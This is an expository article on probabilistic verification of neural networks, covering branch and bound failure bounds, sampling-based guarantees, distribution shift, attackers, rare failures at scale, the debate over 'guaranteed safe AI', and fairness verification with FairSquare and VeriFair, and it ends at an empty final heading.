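Suppose a network with two inputs computes y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The inputs are uniform on the unit square, an output above 0.8 is a failure, and the failure probability p must be at most 0.05. The network fails when x₁ + x₂ > 1.8. These inputs form a triangle in the top right corner of the square with two sides of length 0.2, so p = 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02, which meets the requirement. Nobody can draw the failure region of a real network this way, so the verifier has to work with ranges.

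For the whole square, interval arithmetic gives a y between 0 and 1, a range that includes both safe and failing values. The verifier therefore cuts the square into four smaller squares with sides of 0.5. In the top left square, x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 0.5 and every input is safe. The bottom two squares are safe for similar reasons. All failures must lie in the top right square, so p is at most its area, 0.25.

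Cutting that square into four again leaves one undecided square with sides of 0.25, and the bound falls to 0.0625. The third round cuts this square into four with sides of 0.125. One is safe because y is at most 0.75 there, but y can exceed 0.8 in the other three. Their total area is 3 × 0.125², or about 0.047, which is below 0.05. The verifier has therefore proved the requirement without finding a failing input or computing p.

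| Round | Side of the new squares | Undecided squares | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 0 | 0.0469 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 7 | 0.0117 | 0.0391 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 13 | 0.0146 | 0.0273 |

The lower bound comes from squares in which every input fails. Round four produces the first of these, including the corner square, where y is at least 0.875. That round would have disproved a requirement of p ≤ 0.01. If the limit had been exactly 0.02, the two bounds would have kept approaching it without ever showing whether the requirement held. Boetius and colleagues prove that their version of the method always reaches an answer, except in borderline cases like this one.

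Their algorithm replaces interval arithmetic with the tighter linear bounds that ordinary verifiers use. It always works on the pieces with the largest probability and splits each along one input, chosen by a quick estimate of which split will help most. The bounds on the probability are valid throughout, so engineers can stop the algorithm once those bounds are tight enough.

The inputs don't have to be uniformly distributed, but the verifier must be able to calculate the probability of any box. If the inputs are independent, it multiplies the probabilities that each input falls within its range in the box. The algorithm also handles categories, such as a person's occupation, and dependent variables described by a Bayesian network, which builds a joint distribution from simpler ones. For correlated normal inputs, Boetius and colleagues add a first layer to the network that turns independent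 inputs into correlated ones.

### Why counting is harder than searching

When a network encodes a logical formula, one assignment of 0s and 1s that makes the formula true is enough to show that the property doesn't hold for every input. Finding the failure probability requires counting all such assignments. For "(A or B) and (B or C)", setting every variable to 1 works, as do 4 of the other 7 assignments. Setting every variable to 1 also works in longer formulas of this kind, but nobody has a fast general method for counting all the assignments that work.

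Counting problems of this type form a class called #P ("sharp P"). Boetius and colleagues credit Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) with proving that computing the exact share of failing inputs is as hard as any problem in the class, which makes probabilistic verification in general *#P-hard*. With an exact count, one could also answer the yes-or-no question, since a worst-case property of this kind holds only if the count is zero.

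As the example shows, bounding p is often much easier than computing it exactly, but not when p is very close to ε. A method that could always decide quickly whether p ≤ ε, for any ε, could also find the exact value by testing successive values of ε. Boetius and colleagues point out that #P-hardness doesn't determine which problems engineers can solve in practice.

In practice, the main obstacle is the number of inputs. From the third round of the example on, each round roughly halves the undecided area and doubles the number of undecided squares, because these squares lie along the triangle's edge. With five inputs, the edge has four dimensions, so halving the undecided region takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes. With nine inputs it takes about 256 times as many, and with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit about 10²³⁵ times as many, if the edge depends on every pixel.

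### How far the algorithms reach

Boetius and colleagues compared their algorithm with two earlier ones, FairSquare and SpaceScanner. FairSquare checks fairness requirements, and its test problems have two or three inputs and networks with one or two neurons. On the problems both solved, the new algorithm took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44 seconds. SpaceScanner took an average of 33 minutes per problem to measure the robustness of one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, while the new algorithm took 21 seconds on slower hardware. SpaceScanner and the training data were unavailable, so the 33 minutes is a published figure for different starting inputs. Only two of the network's five inputs vary in these problems, which makes them easier.

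In a harder test, all five inputs vary uniformly over the region that Property 2 covers. In that region, "clear of conflict" must never be the least likely advice. The table gives the proved bounds on p for three networks. The exact values come from another program, ProVe_SLR, as measured by its developers.

| Network | Exact p | Time for exact p | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
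|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

To find the algorithm's limits, Boetius and colleagues trained networks on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared the results for men and women. The algorithm finished in less than 30 minutes for networks with up to seven inputs, but reached the one-hour time limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. Enlarging a four-input network from 10 neurons to 10,000 barely changed the running time. Size may still matter in other cases, because the larger networks predicted income no better and may have drawn equally simple boundaries between high and low earners.

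Li and colleagues try to make fewer unnecessary cuts. Their method runs the network on random inputs to find roughly where safe outputs turn unsafe, then fits a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no cuts, along that boundary. An ordinary verifier checks each resulting box, which they call a *probabilistic hull*, so an unlucky sample leads to badly placed cuts but not to a false bound.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the method took 47 seconds to 6.4 minutes and left a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between the bounds. A competing program, ProbStar, was slower and left larger gaps on all nine. Li and colleagues also tried simple branch and bound, which hadn't finished after two hours, but their version always halves the longest side and lacks the estimates that Boetius and colleagues use to choose their cuts.

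The method was also tested on networks that control a landing rocket, with nine inputs and 100 neurons. It took 13 to 34 seconds, but the gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. The method stops when no undecided box has a probability above 0.001, even if the total probability of these boxes is large. A gap of 65 points therefore means that at least 650 undecided boxes remained.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

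For worst-case properties, verifiers usually handle image networks by splitting on the sign of a neuron's input. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does the same for probabilities. In the example with y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), one split is enough. If the neuron is inactive, y is 0, which is safe. If it is active, y is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the failing region is the triangle itself.

According to Boetius and colleagues, neuron splitting is hard to use for probabilities because the pieces are no longer boxes. There is no simple formula for the probability of a region with hundreds of dimensions and many slanted sides.

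Wang and Tsiotras tested the method mostly on single images with a small amount of normally distributed noise. For the digits and photographs, the correct class had to outscore one randomly chosen wrong class with probability at least 0.95. The table shows the share of problems each approach solved within two minutes. Wang and Tsiotras tried two rules for choosing the next neuron, and the figures are for the better one.

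| Networks | Inputs | Splitting the input space | Splitting on neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Small sentence classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Digit classifiers, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| Digit classifiers, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| Convolutional photograph classifiers, 4 layers | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |

Neuron splitting clearly does better when there are many inputs. The size of the advantage is less certain, because both programs handled only 4 or 8 pieces at a time on most of these problems, while the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues is designed to process many at once.

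The method is sound in theory, but the experiments don't produce proofs. Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each piece from 100,000 random samples, so their results hold only with a stated confidence, which was above 99.99% in almost every case. That figure may be slightly too high, because the formula used to calculate it assumes a fixed stopping point, while the program checks its estimates after every split and stops once they are favourable.

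Ordinary testing would also take much less computation here. The requirement allows a failure probability of 0.05, and testing 180 noisy copies of an image without a failure shows with 99.99% confidence that the network meets it. Neuron splitting will offer nothing beyond testing until someone can calculate or bound the probabilities of the pieces without sampling.

### What a proved bound adds to testing

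A proved bound has no α, and the computation it needs doesn't have to grow in proportion to 1/ε. The earlier toy network fails only when both inputs are below 0.001. If the limit is ε = 0.00001, a test needs about 300,000 inputs without a failure to reach 95% confidence. If the verifier's ranges are tight enough to prove that every square not touching the failing corner is free of failures, only one square stays undecided in each round. After nine rounds, or 36 range calculations, that square's area is 0.0000038, which is below ε, so the proof is complete. If the failing corner were small enough, 15 rounds would prove a limit of one in a billion, for which a test needs 3 billion inputs.

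The published results are far from this. The lowest proved limit in the ACAS Xu table is 0.29%, after an hour. For failures that common, testing is faster and more precise. On network 4,3, a test with 100,000 random inputs takes seconds and would typically show, with 99.9% confidence, that p is at most about 1.55%. The proved limit after an hour is certain but higher, at 1.75%.

The proof also requires a formula for the input distribution. Nobody has one for a car's camera images, so the experiments with images add artificial noise to one stored image. For the census networks, Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to the data. The bounds are certain for the fitted distribution but don't account for error in the fit. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that they also don't account for rounding when they add up the probabilities, though this is a smaller concern.

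### Combining proof and sampling

Several methods use sampling for one part of the argument and proof for the rest. Their guarantees differ in what is random, though they can look alike because they attach a confidence level to a statement about robustness.

A verifier needs a range for every neuron to draw its straight-line limits, and interval arithmetic makes these ranges wider with each layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. Its output lies between −33 and 18.9, but interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, instead runs the network on random inputs from the allowed region and estimates each neuron's range from the resulting values, so the ranges are random.

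The verifier still tries to prove a worst-case property, local robustness. But a sampled range can be too narrow, and the verifier may then report that a network is robust when it isn't. The method is therefore sound only with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Marzari and colleagues report that accepting this risk lets them certify perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers can.

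The justification for PT-LiRPA's ranges comes partly from extreme value theory, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how much larger the values could get. As with RoMA, a finite sample cannot rule out a narrow spike between the sampled points without an assumption about how the values behave there. PT-LiRPA is therefore most useful when an ordinary verifier has run out of time without giving an answer.

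*Randomised smoothing*, one of the methods that Marzari and colleagues use for comparison, supports a worst-case claim about a different network. This smoothed network adds normally distributed noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and gives the most common answer. Suppose at least 99% of all possible noisy copies of an image get the answer "7". Changing the image's pixel values only gradually changes which noisy copies are likely. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, a change of distance σ leaves the share at 91% or more, and the share cannot fall to 50% until the distance reaches 2.33σ. The smoothed network therefore still answers "7" after any change smaller than 2.33σ, whatever its direction.

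That step is a mathematical proof and doesn't need the weights or an input distribution. The 99% comes from a sample. If the network answers "7" for all 300 noisy copies, the true share is at least 99% with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula used in ordinary testing. Only the noise is random, and α is the chance that the sample makes the share look higher than it is.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed version of the network, and the original may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation. Engineers therefore have to deploy the smoothed version, which runs the original network on many noisy copies of each input. It can't try every possible noisy copy, so it estimates the majority answer from a sample and occasionally gets it wrong.

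Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, instead sample inputs from the input distribution D. For each one, they record the network's confidence in its answer and run a local check to find the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. If no sampled input with confidence above a chosen threshold has a different answer within distance r, then inputs that have both properties are rare in D. This is close to certified accuracy, the share of test images on which a network is provably robust, with a statistical bound added.

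Suppose engineers want to show that fewer than 1% of inputs are both confidently classified and not robust, and they allow a 5% chance of error overall. They need to sample about 6,500 inputs, according to the formula that Blohm and colleagues use. If at least 40% of inputs in use get a confident answer, then fewer than 0.01 / 0.4 = 2.5% of the confident answers are not robust. The 40% lower bound also has to be estimated from the sample, and half of the 5% covers the chance that this bound is wrong.

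The sample size doesn't depend on the number of inputs to the network. Blohm and colleagues call this remarkable, but it is true of any test that counts failures. If r and the threshold were fixed in advance, about 300 sampled inputs would be enough for the 1% figure. The larger sample lets engineers choose both after seeing the results, because the guarantee covers every combination at once.

The local check, by contrast, gets harder with larger networks and more inputs. At 100 seconds per input, a common time limit in the verification competition, 6,500 checks would take about seven and a half days on one machine, and some would end without an answer. Blohm and colleagues also allow a faster check that searches for a nearby counterexample. This search can miss the nearest counterexample and make the network look more robust than it is, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that error.

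## What does a probabilistic guarantee leave out?

Tested and proved bounds both limit the average failure rate over inputs from a distribution D. Once the network is in use, the inputs may stop following D, or an attacker may choose them, and then the bound may not hold. Even a rare failure can happen regularly if the network is used millions of times. An average also doesn't show which inputs cause failures or how much harm each failure does.

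### When the inputs change

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 0.0001 of images in clear weather and on 0.01 of images in fog. If 0.5% of the images show fog, then

p = 0.995 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00015.

The operator then moves the cars to a coastal city where 10% of images show fog. The same sum now gives p ≈ 0.0011, about seven times as high, although the network hasn't changed. With a limit of ε = 0.0002, the network would meet the requirement in the first city, but in the second p would be more than five times the limit.

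Engineers rarely know the failure rate in every condition. If they know only how far the new distribution D′ is from D, they can either add an error term or multiply by a factor. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) sets out both of these general techniques.

The additive bound uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of inputs. (Some authors define it as twice this figure.) The failing inputs are one such set, so

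p′ ≤ p + TV(D, D′),

where p′ is the failure probability under D′. If only the share of fog changes, the distance is 0.10 − 0.005 = 0.095. The bound is therefore about 0.095, which is 87 times the true p′.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves an additive bound of this type and concludes that its method is robust to distribution shift. That conclusion is reasonable for a 90% guarantee, because a shift of 0.01 still leaves 89%. But the same shift raises a limit of 0.0001 on the probability of failure to 0.0101, about a hundred times higher. The limit rises this much because all the added probability could fall on failing inputs, however rare they were before.

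Most shifts are less harmful than that. As *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) explains for classifiers of tabular data, accuracy falls only if the shift moves probability into the region where the classifier makes mistakes, and it improves if the shift moves probability out of that region. If fog disappeared, p would fall to 0.0001.

The multiplicative bound uses the largest *density ratio*, which is the largest factor by which any input has become more likely. Foggy images are 20 times as common in the second city, so p′ is at most 20 × 0.00015 = 0.003, less than three times the true value. This bound remains useful for small ε because it shrinks in proportion to p. But if D contained no snow and D′ contains some, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

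A probabilistic guarantee based on past data may not hold if the inputs change after deployment. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies a fast learned model that screens electricity grids for overloads and skips the full check when a case looks safe. A certificate based on past data allowed violations in at most 15% of the skipped cases. This limit held on one test grid, but on two others the violation rate reached 50% to 86%. According to the paper, a learned controller can itself push a grid into a more heavily loaded state, so deploying a network can change the distribution of its inputs.

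*CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, had better results. Its developers set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 19 of 20 transfers, the violation rate for omissions stayed within the 15% limit, and in the other it was 15.5%. The thresholds had started with a wide margin, which absorbed much of the shift. In the fog example, the original margin would have to be sevenfold to absorb the shift. The formal guarantee still didn't apply to any of the *CARE* transfers, and the developers recommend recalibrating the system for each new setting.

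If engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can reweight their old test results. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Available Guardrails* on classifiers that sort users' requests and give an answer only when it seems reliable. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the total, the share of answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

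Reweighting can't help when the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, as they would if a new law changed the meaning of a road sign, because every density ratio is then 1. When Priye and colleagues simulated a 5% shift of this kind, newly labelled data restored accuracy, but the system answered only about half as many requests as before, and with a 10% shift it stopped answering.

### Guarantees for many distributions, monitoring and new tests

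Engineers can instead ask for a bound that holds for a whole set of distributions. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, define a general form of this requirement. For failure probabilities, it becomes

∀D ∈ S: p(D) ≤ ε,

where S is the set of distributions and p(D) is the failure probability under D. This is a worst-case statement about distributions and a probabilistic one about inputs.

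The bounds that can be proved are often weak. Berrada and colleagues tested whether a network's confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones under a whole class of noise distributions. On their measure, perfect separation scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. They raised the proved minimum score from 5% to 23%, which is a large improvement but still doesn't prove that the network does better than guessing.

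In *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, Kishida (2025) takes S to be every distribution with a given mean and covariance, which describe the average input and how the inputs vary. Engineers can estimate both from data without assuming a normal distribution, but covering every distribution in S requires a much larger safety margin. To keep a single quantity below a limit with probability 0.9999, the limit must be 3.7 standard deviations above the mean if the quantity is normally distributed. If engineers know only the mean and standard deviation, the limit must be 100 standard deviations above the mean. S also excludes any shift that changes the mean or covariance, and more fog would probably change both.

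S can also contain every distribution within a certain *Wasserstein distance* of D. This distance is the average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the change in accuracy for networks that use randomised smoothing. If the smoothing noise has standard deviation σ and inputs move by 0.1σ on average, accuracy can fall by up to 4 percentage points. This bound is also additive. For it to keep the added failure probability below 0.0001, inputs would have to move by less than about 0.00025σ on average.

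Developers can also prepare for a shift during training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses a method that minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training data. It compares this with a method that doesn't require developers to choose a maximum distance. They instead set a target loss, and the method limits how fast the loss can rise above that target as the distribution moves away. With either method, developers still have to verify or test the trained network.

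Monitoring can restrict the neural network to conditions that engineers have tested. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. The paper uses fault trees to identify conditions that could contribute to a collision, such as fog, rain, poor light and speed, and combines them with evidence about the neural network in a Bayesian network. As the car drives, sensors measure these conditions. The system grades fog, for example, into five levels by visibility, the worst being below 60 metres. It then recalculates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

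In the coastal city, a monitor that recognised fog in 90% of foggy images and handed control to a driver would miss the fog in 1% of all images. While in control, the network would then fail on about 0.00019 of all images instead of 0.0011, assuming that it fails equally often in detected and undetected fog. But a monitor can only detect conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure. *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitors also don't have the correct answers during use. They can report fog but not a pedestrian that the network has missed.

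Monitoring can also be slow. In one experiment by Priye and colleagues, 2.5% of the correct answers changed while the inputs stayed the same. Monitoring detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time, and the system would have kept serving users in the meantime.

The most direct remedy is to test again on inputs from the new distribution. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) certifies a controller by running it from N random starting states in its actual operating environment. If k runs become unsafe, a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1 describes the probability of a safe run. With no unsafe runs, this gives the same result as the zero-failure test. Limiting the failure probability to 0.0001 at 95% confidence would therefore take another 30,000 runs after every significant shift. The electricity study also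 recommends checking fresh samples, because nobody knows the density ratio that reweighting would require. Testing again gives a valid bound for the new distribution, but it can't undo failures that occurred before anyone noticed the shift.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The earlier toy network fails on one random input in a million. But an attacker who knows that it fails when both numbers are below 0.001 can make it fail every time by entering 0.0005 for both. Anyone who learns of this input can use it on every copy of the network.

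An attacker who doesn't know where the failures are can search for them. Random guessing takes a million attempts on average, or about 17 minutes at 1,000 attempts per second. Splitting, the staged search that testers use to estimate the probability of rare failures, would find a failing input with roughly 6,000 attempts. A tiny failure probability therefore gives no protection against someone who can choose inputs freely and try many of them.

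A worst-case property is the right requirement when an attacker can choose or alter the input and a single failure would do serious harm. It protects the system only if the set P includes everything the attacker can do. A proof that small pixel changes can't alter the network's reading of a road sign doesn't protect against someone who covers half the sign with tape. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticizes research on attacks for often limiting the total pixel change, although real alterations come from rain, fog or people who modify the scene.

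Marzari and colleagues object that worst-case verification can be too conservative, because a single improbable failure, such as one caused by changing one pixel, makes a whole region fail. This is a good reason to measure the probability of failure when the changes come from sensor noise, but it matters little when they come from an attacker, who needs only one failing input, however improbable.

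Some uses call for a mixture of probabilistic and worst-case requirements. Traffic determines which signs a car passes, but a vandal may decide how to alter them. The requirement could be that, for at least 99% of signs drawn from D, no alteration in a defined set changes the network's answer. Blohm and colleagues' method checks a requirement of this type. Meeting this requirement doesn't protect the car if the vandal can also choose which sign to alter, because the vandal will choose one from the remaining 1%.

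### Rare failures at scale

If a network fails once in a million uses on average, the probability of at least one failure in ten million independent uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995,

and the expected number of failures is ten. One user might never see a failure, while the company that runs the service should expect them regularly.

Engineers can account for this by choosing ε based on the total number of uses. For a 95% chance of no failure in ten million uses, ε must be about five in a billion. A test of that limit that allows no failures would need roughly 600 million inputs.

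Developers of language models face this problem because a model that behaves well in a small trial may later receive billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that scale from smaller tests. For each query, they estimate the probability that it produces a harmful response, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they extrapolate from that trend. They report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The forecasts can warn developers early, but they depend on the trend continuing, as RoMA's estimates depend on a fitted curve.

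Copies of the same network may also fail together. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all act unsafely because of the same software fault. Suppose the ten million uses come in 10,000 groups of 1,000, and either every use in a group fails or none does. The average is still ten failures, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of at least 1,000 at once. A limit on p permits both scattered failures and mass failures. If a mass failure would overwhelm hospitals or block a city's roads, engineers need a separate limit on the number of simultaneous failures.

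### What an average hides

In the first city, the pedestrian detector had an average failure probability of 0.00015 but failed on 1% of foggy images, 67 times the average. Someone who always drives on a foggy coast road gets little benefit from the low average. The same problem affects a medical network that works well overall but badly for a small group of patients.

Engineers can set a separate limit on the failure probability for each condition or group. This also partly solves the problem of distribution shift. If the failure probability is at most 0.001 in each of clear weather, rain and fog, it is at most 0.001 under any mix of the three. A new condition or a change in the fog itself could still invalidate the bound.

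Separate limits require more data. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in fog is at most 0.001, engineers need about 3,000 foggy images without a failure. If they drew images at random in the first city, they would need about 600,000 to get that many foggy ones, so they should collect foggy images on purpose.

Checking many groups also creates more chances for a bad one to pass by luck. To keep the overall chance of a wrong certificate at α, engineers can test each of J groups at α/J. Priye and colleagues calculate how many examples this requires for a system that must answer correctly at least 90% of the time, with α = 0.05. The table shows the number each group needs for an 80% chance of getting its certificate.

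| Number of groups | True error rate | Examples per group | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Most of the increase per group arises because the 9% error rate is close to the 10% limit. Merging groups reduces the overall increase but can hide the differences that the separate limits were meant to reveal. When Priye and colleagues allowed merges only within meaningful categories, the share of requests the certified system could answer fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. They advise keeping legally defined groups and groups that matter for fairness separate, even if the system can then answer fewer requests.

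A failure probability also gives every failure the same weight. Stopping 10 centimetres too close to an obstacle and stopping 5 metres too late can both violate a braking requirement. Aviation regulators set a lower maximum probability for more severe failure conditions, and engineers can do the same for a network if they can classify its failures by severity.

Kishida uses a measure from finance, *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose the loss is how far a car stops past a safety line, negative if it stops before the line, and the average over the worst 1% of stops must not be positive. If 0.1% of stops overrun by 1 metre and the next 0.9% end half a metre before the line, the average is −0.35 metres and the car passes. If the overrun is 5 metres instead, the average is 0.05 metres and the car fails, even though the probability of an overrun is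 still 0.1%.

Kishida's method applies this limit to every distribution with the given mean and covariance, so it accounts for both severity and uncertainty about the distribution. Meeting the limit also ensures that the failure probability is at most 1%. But engineers must express harm as a number, and many mild cases can still offset a severe one in an average.

### The dispute over the word "guarantee"

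In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

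Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and models, and that figures for physical systems are only estimates. He also doubts that a low failure rate is enough when the harm would be catastrophic. A machine that makes DNA to order and produces a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time would be unacceptable, especially if people were trying to misuse it.

Defenders of the proposal reply that it never required a failure rate of zero. The specification may limit the probability of harm. A strong verifier would formally prove that limit, but one that calculates the probability and converges at a known rate would also count. Dickson answers that the cases people care about most would still need near certainty, and that establishing even a modest probability would require an extremely detailed model of the world.

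The defenders describe the proposal correctly, but allowing probabilities doesn't resolve the objection about physical systems. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million in the world model, and engineers are 99% sure that the model is accurate. If the model is wrong, the proof sets no limit on the probability of harm, so the overall probability could be as high as about 1%. The bound is guaranteed only within the model, and engineers can't be more certain that it holds in the world than they are that the model is accurate.

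A specification can set the allowed failure probability ε far below 1%, which weakens Dickson's point about catastrophic harm as an objection to probabilities in general. The objection is stronger where attackers are involved, because they can look for the failures that even a small ε allows.

The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* uses the word "guarantee" for both worst-case and probabilistic results, but lists limits for each. Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems and also need assumptions about the environment. Some workshop participants worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it became less safe. For example, a car might brake hard for every shadow. Probabilistic guarantees suit complex systems better, but they may miss rare events and depend on the input distribution. The report asks developers to state such assumptions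 explicitly.

It also warns that probabilistic guarantees are difficult to combine in larger systems, particularly those that mix AI with ordinary software. Suppose engineers have proved that a braking program stops the car whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, and the detector fails on at most 1 in 10,000 images. Adding up the failure probabilities for the 36,000 images from an hour of driving gives an upper bound of 3.6 on the probability of at least one failure, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To get a useful figure for the car, engineers would need to know how the detector's failures cluster and how many consecutive misses the braking program can tolerate.

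## Why does each kind of requirement still have its own method?

Researchers have built separate methods for checking probabilistic requirements on hiring decisions, noisy images, airport signs and chatbots, even though every such requirement limits how often something happens. Two requirements that don't fit the simple form p ≤ ε help explain why. One compares how a network treats two groups of people, and the other limits how often a language model gives a harmful answer.

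### Comparing two groups

A US guideline on hiring discrimination, the "80% rule", says that minority candidates should receive job offers at a rate at least 80% of the rate for majority candidates. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, write it for women and men as

Pr(offer, given a woman) / Pr(offer, given a man) ≥ 0.8.

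To check this form of group fairness, a tester has to estimate two rates and divide one by the other, which magnifies the uncertainty. Suppose the rate for women is between 0.30 and 0.34 and the rate for men is between 0.36 and 0.40. The ratio could be as low as 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 or as high as 0.34/0.36 ≈ 0.94, so the tester can't tell whether the network meets the minimum of 0.8. If better bounds narrow the rates to 0.32–0.33 and 0.37–0.38, the ratio is at least 0.84 and the network meets the requirement.

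The answer also depends on the population. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a rule that offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. They test it on a *population model*, a short program that generates random candidates. In this model, men average 15 years of experience and women average 10, but college rank doesn't differ by sex. The rule doesn't use sex, but about 97.8% of the men and 84.5% of the women would get offers. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.86, so the rule passes. If the employer required more than ten years of experience instead of five, the rates would be about 84.5% for men and 51.1% for women. The ratio would then be 0.61, and the rule would fail.

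Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, presented FairSquare, which they describe as the first verification tool for measuring bias in programs. It takes the decision program and the population model as formulas and rewrites the ratio without conditional probabilities:

[Pr(hired and minority) × Pr(not minority)] / [Pr(hired and not minority) × Pr(minority)].

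Each term is now the probability of a region of inputs, such as all the minority candidates the program hires. A logic solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, finds boxes that lie inside the region. Their total probability is a lower bound on the term, and boxes outside the region give an upper bound. FairSquare keeps adding boxes until both bounds on the ratio lie on the same side of the limit.

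In one example, a program hires people based on college ranking and experience, and minority candidates tend to come from lower-ranked colleges. FairSquare proved that the ratio of the minority hiring rate to the majority hiring rate was below the required minimum of 0.9. After the researchers multiplied the weight of experience by five, FairSquare proved that the ratio was above 0.9.

Bastani and colleagues replaced the boxes with random samples. Their tool, VeriFair, samples people from the population model, runs the network on them and calculates an interval for each group's rate. The intervals come from an inequality that stays valid however often the tool checks the results, so VeriFair can stop as soon as the ratio is clearly above or below the limit. It only has to run the network and the population model and doesn't need formulas for either.

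VeriFair finished each of 39 small problems within 200 seconds, with at most a one in ten billion chance of a wrong answer on each. FairSquare was faster on nine of the problems but failed to finish four within the 15-minute limit. Bastani and colleagues then tried a much larger case, a network that recognises sketches of dogs. Other networks generated the sketches, imitating drawings by people in the United States and elsewhere. The models had more than 16 million parameters. The requirement was that the network should recognise dogs in sketches imitating drawings from outside the United States at least 85% as often as in those imitating American drawings.

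The true ratio was about 0.59, so the network failed. With an error chance of one in 100,000, VeriFair needed 14,000 samples. Reducing that chance to one in ten billion doubled the number to 28,000, and the run took about ten minutes. But with the limit moved to 0.60, close to the true ratio, the tool took 84 hours, and with a limit of 0.59 it had no answer after 96 hours. The number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the error chance, but with the square of 1/distance, where distance is the gap between the true ratio and the limit.

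The same difficulty affects proofs. Boetius and colleagues express the 80% rule with four probabilities, much as FairSquare does, but compute bounds on them using branch and bound. Their tool solved four of the problems on which FairSquare ran out of time, but it can't settle a case where the ratio is exactly 0.8 either. The number of inputs also limits it, while VeriFair can handle any network that it can run enough times.

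The sampled answer has only a one in ten billion chance of error, so a proof would add little here. The population model is a much larger source of doubt. For the dog sketches, a flaw in either generator would change the ratio, and neither more samples nor a proof would reveal the flaw. If no population model is available, Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real people as they arrive. This removes the modelling error, but an unfair network could be in use for some time before the tool detects it.

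Testers also have to choose a definition of fairness. *Equal opportunity* compares the rates among qualified people only. Suppose 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women are qualified, and the network hires exactly those people. The network meets equal opportunity, with a ratio of 1, but fails the 80% rule, with a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Testing for equal opportunity also requires someone to decide who is qualified.

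### Random prompts and random answers

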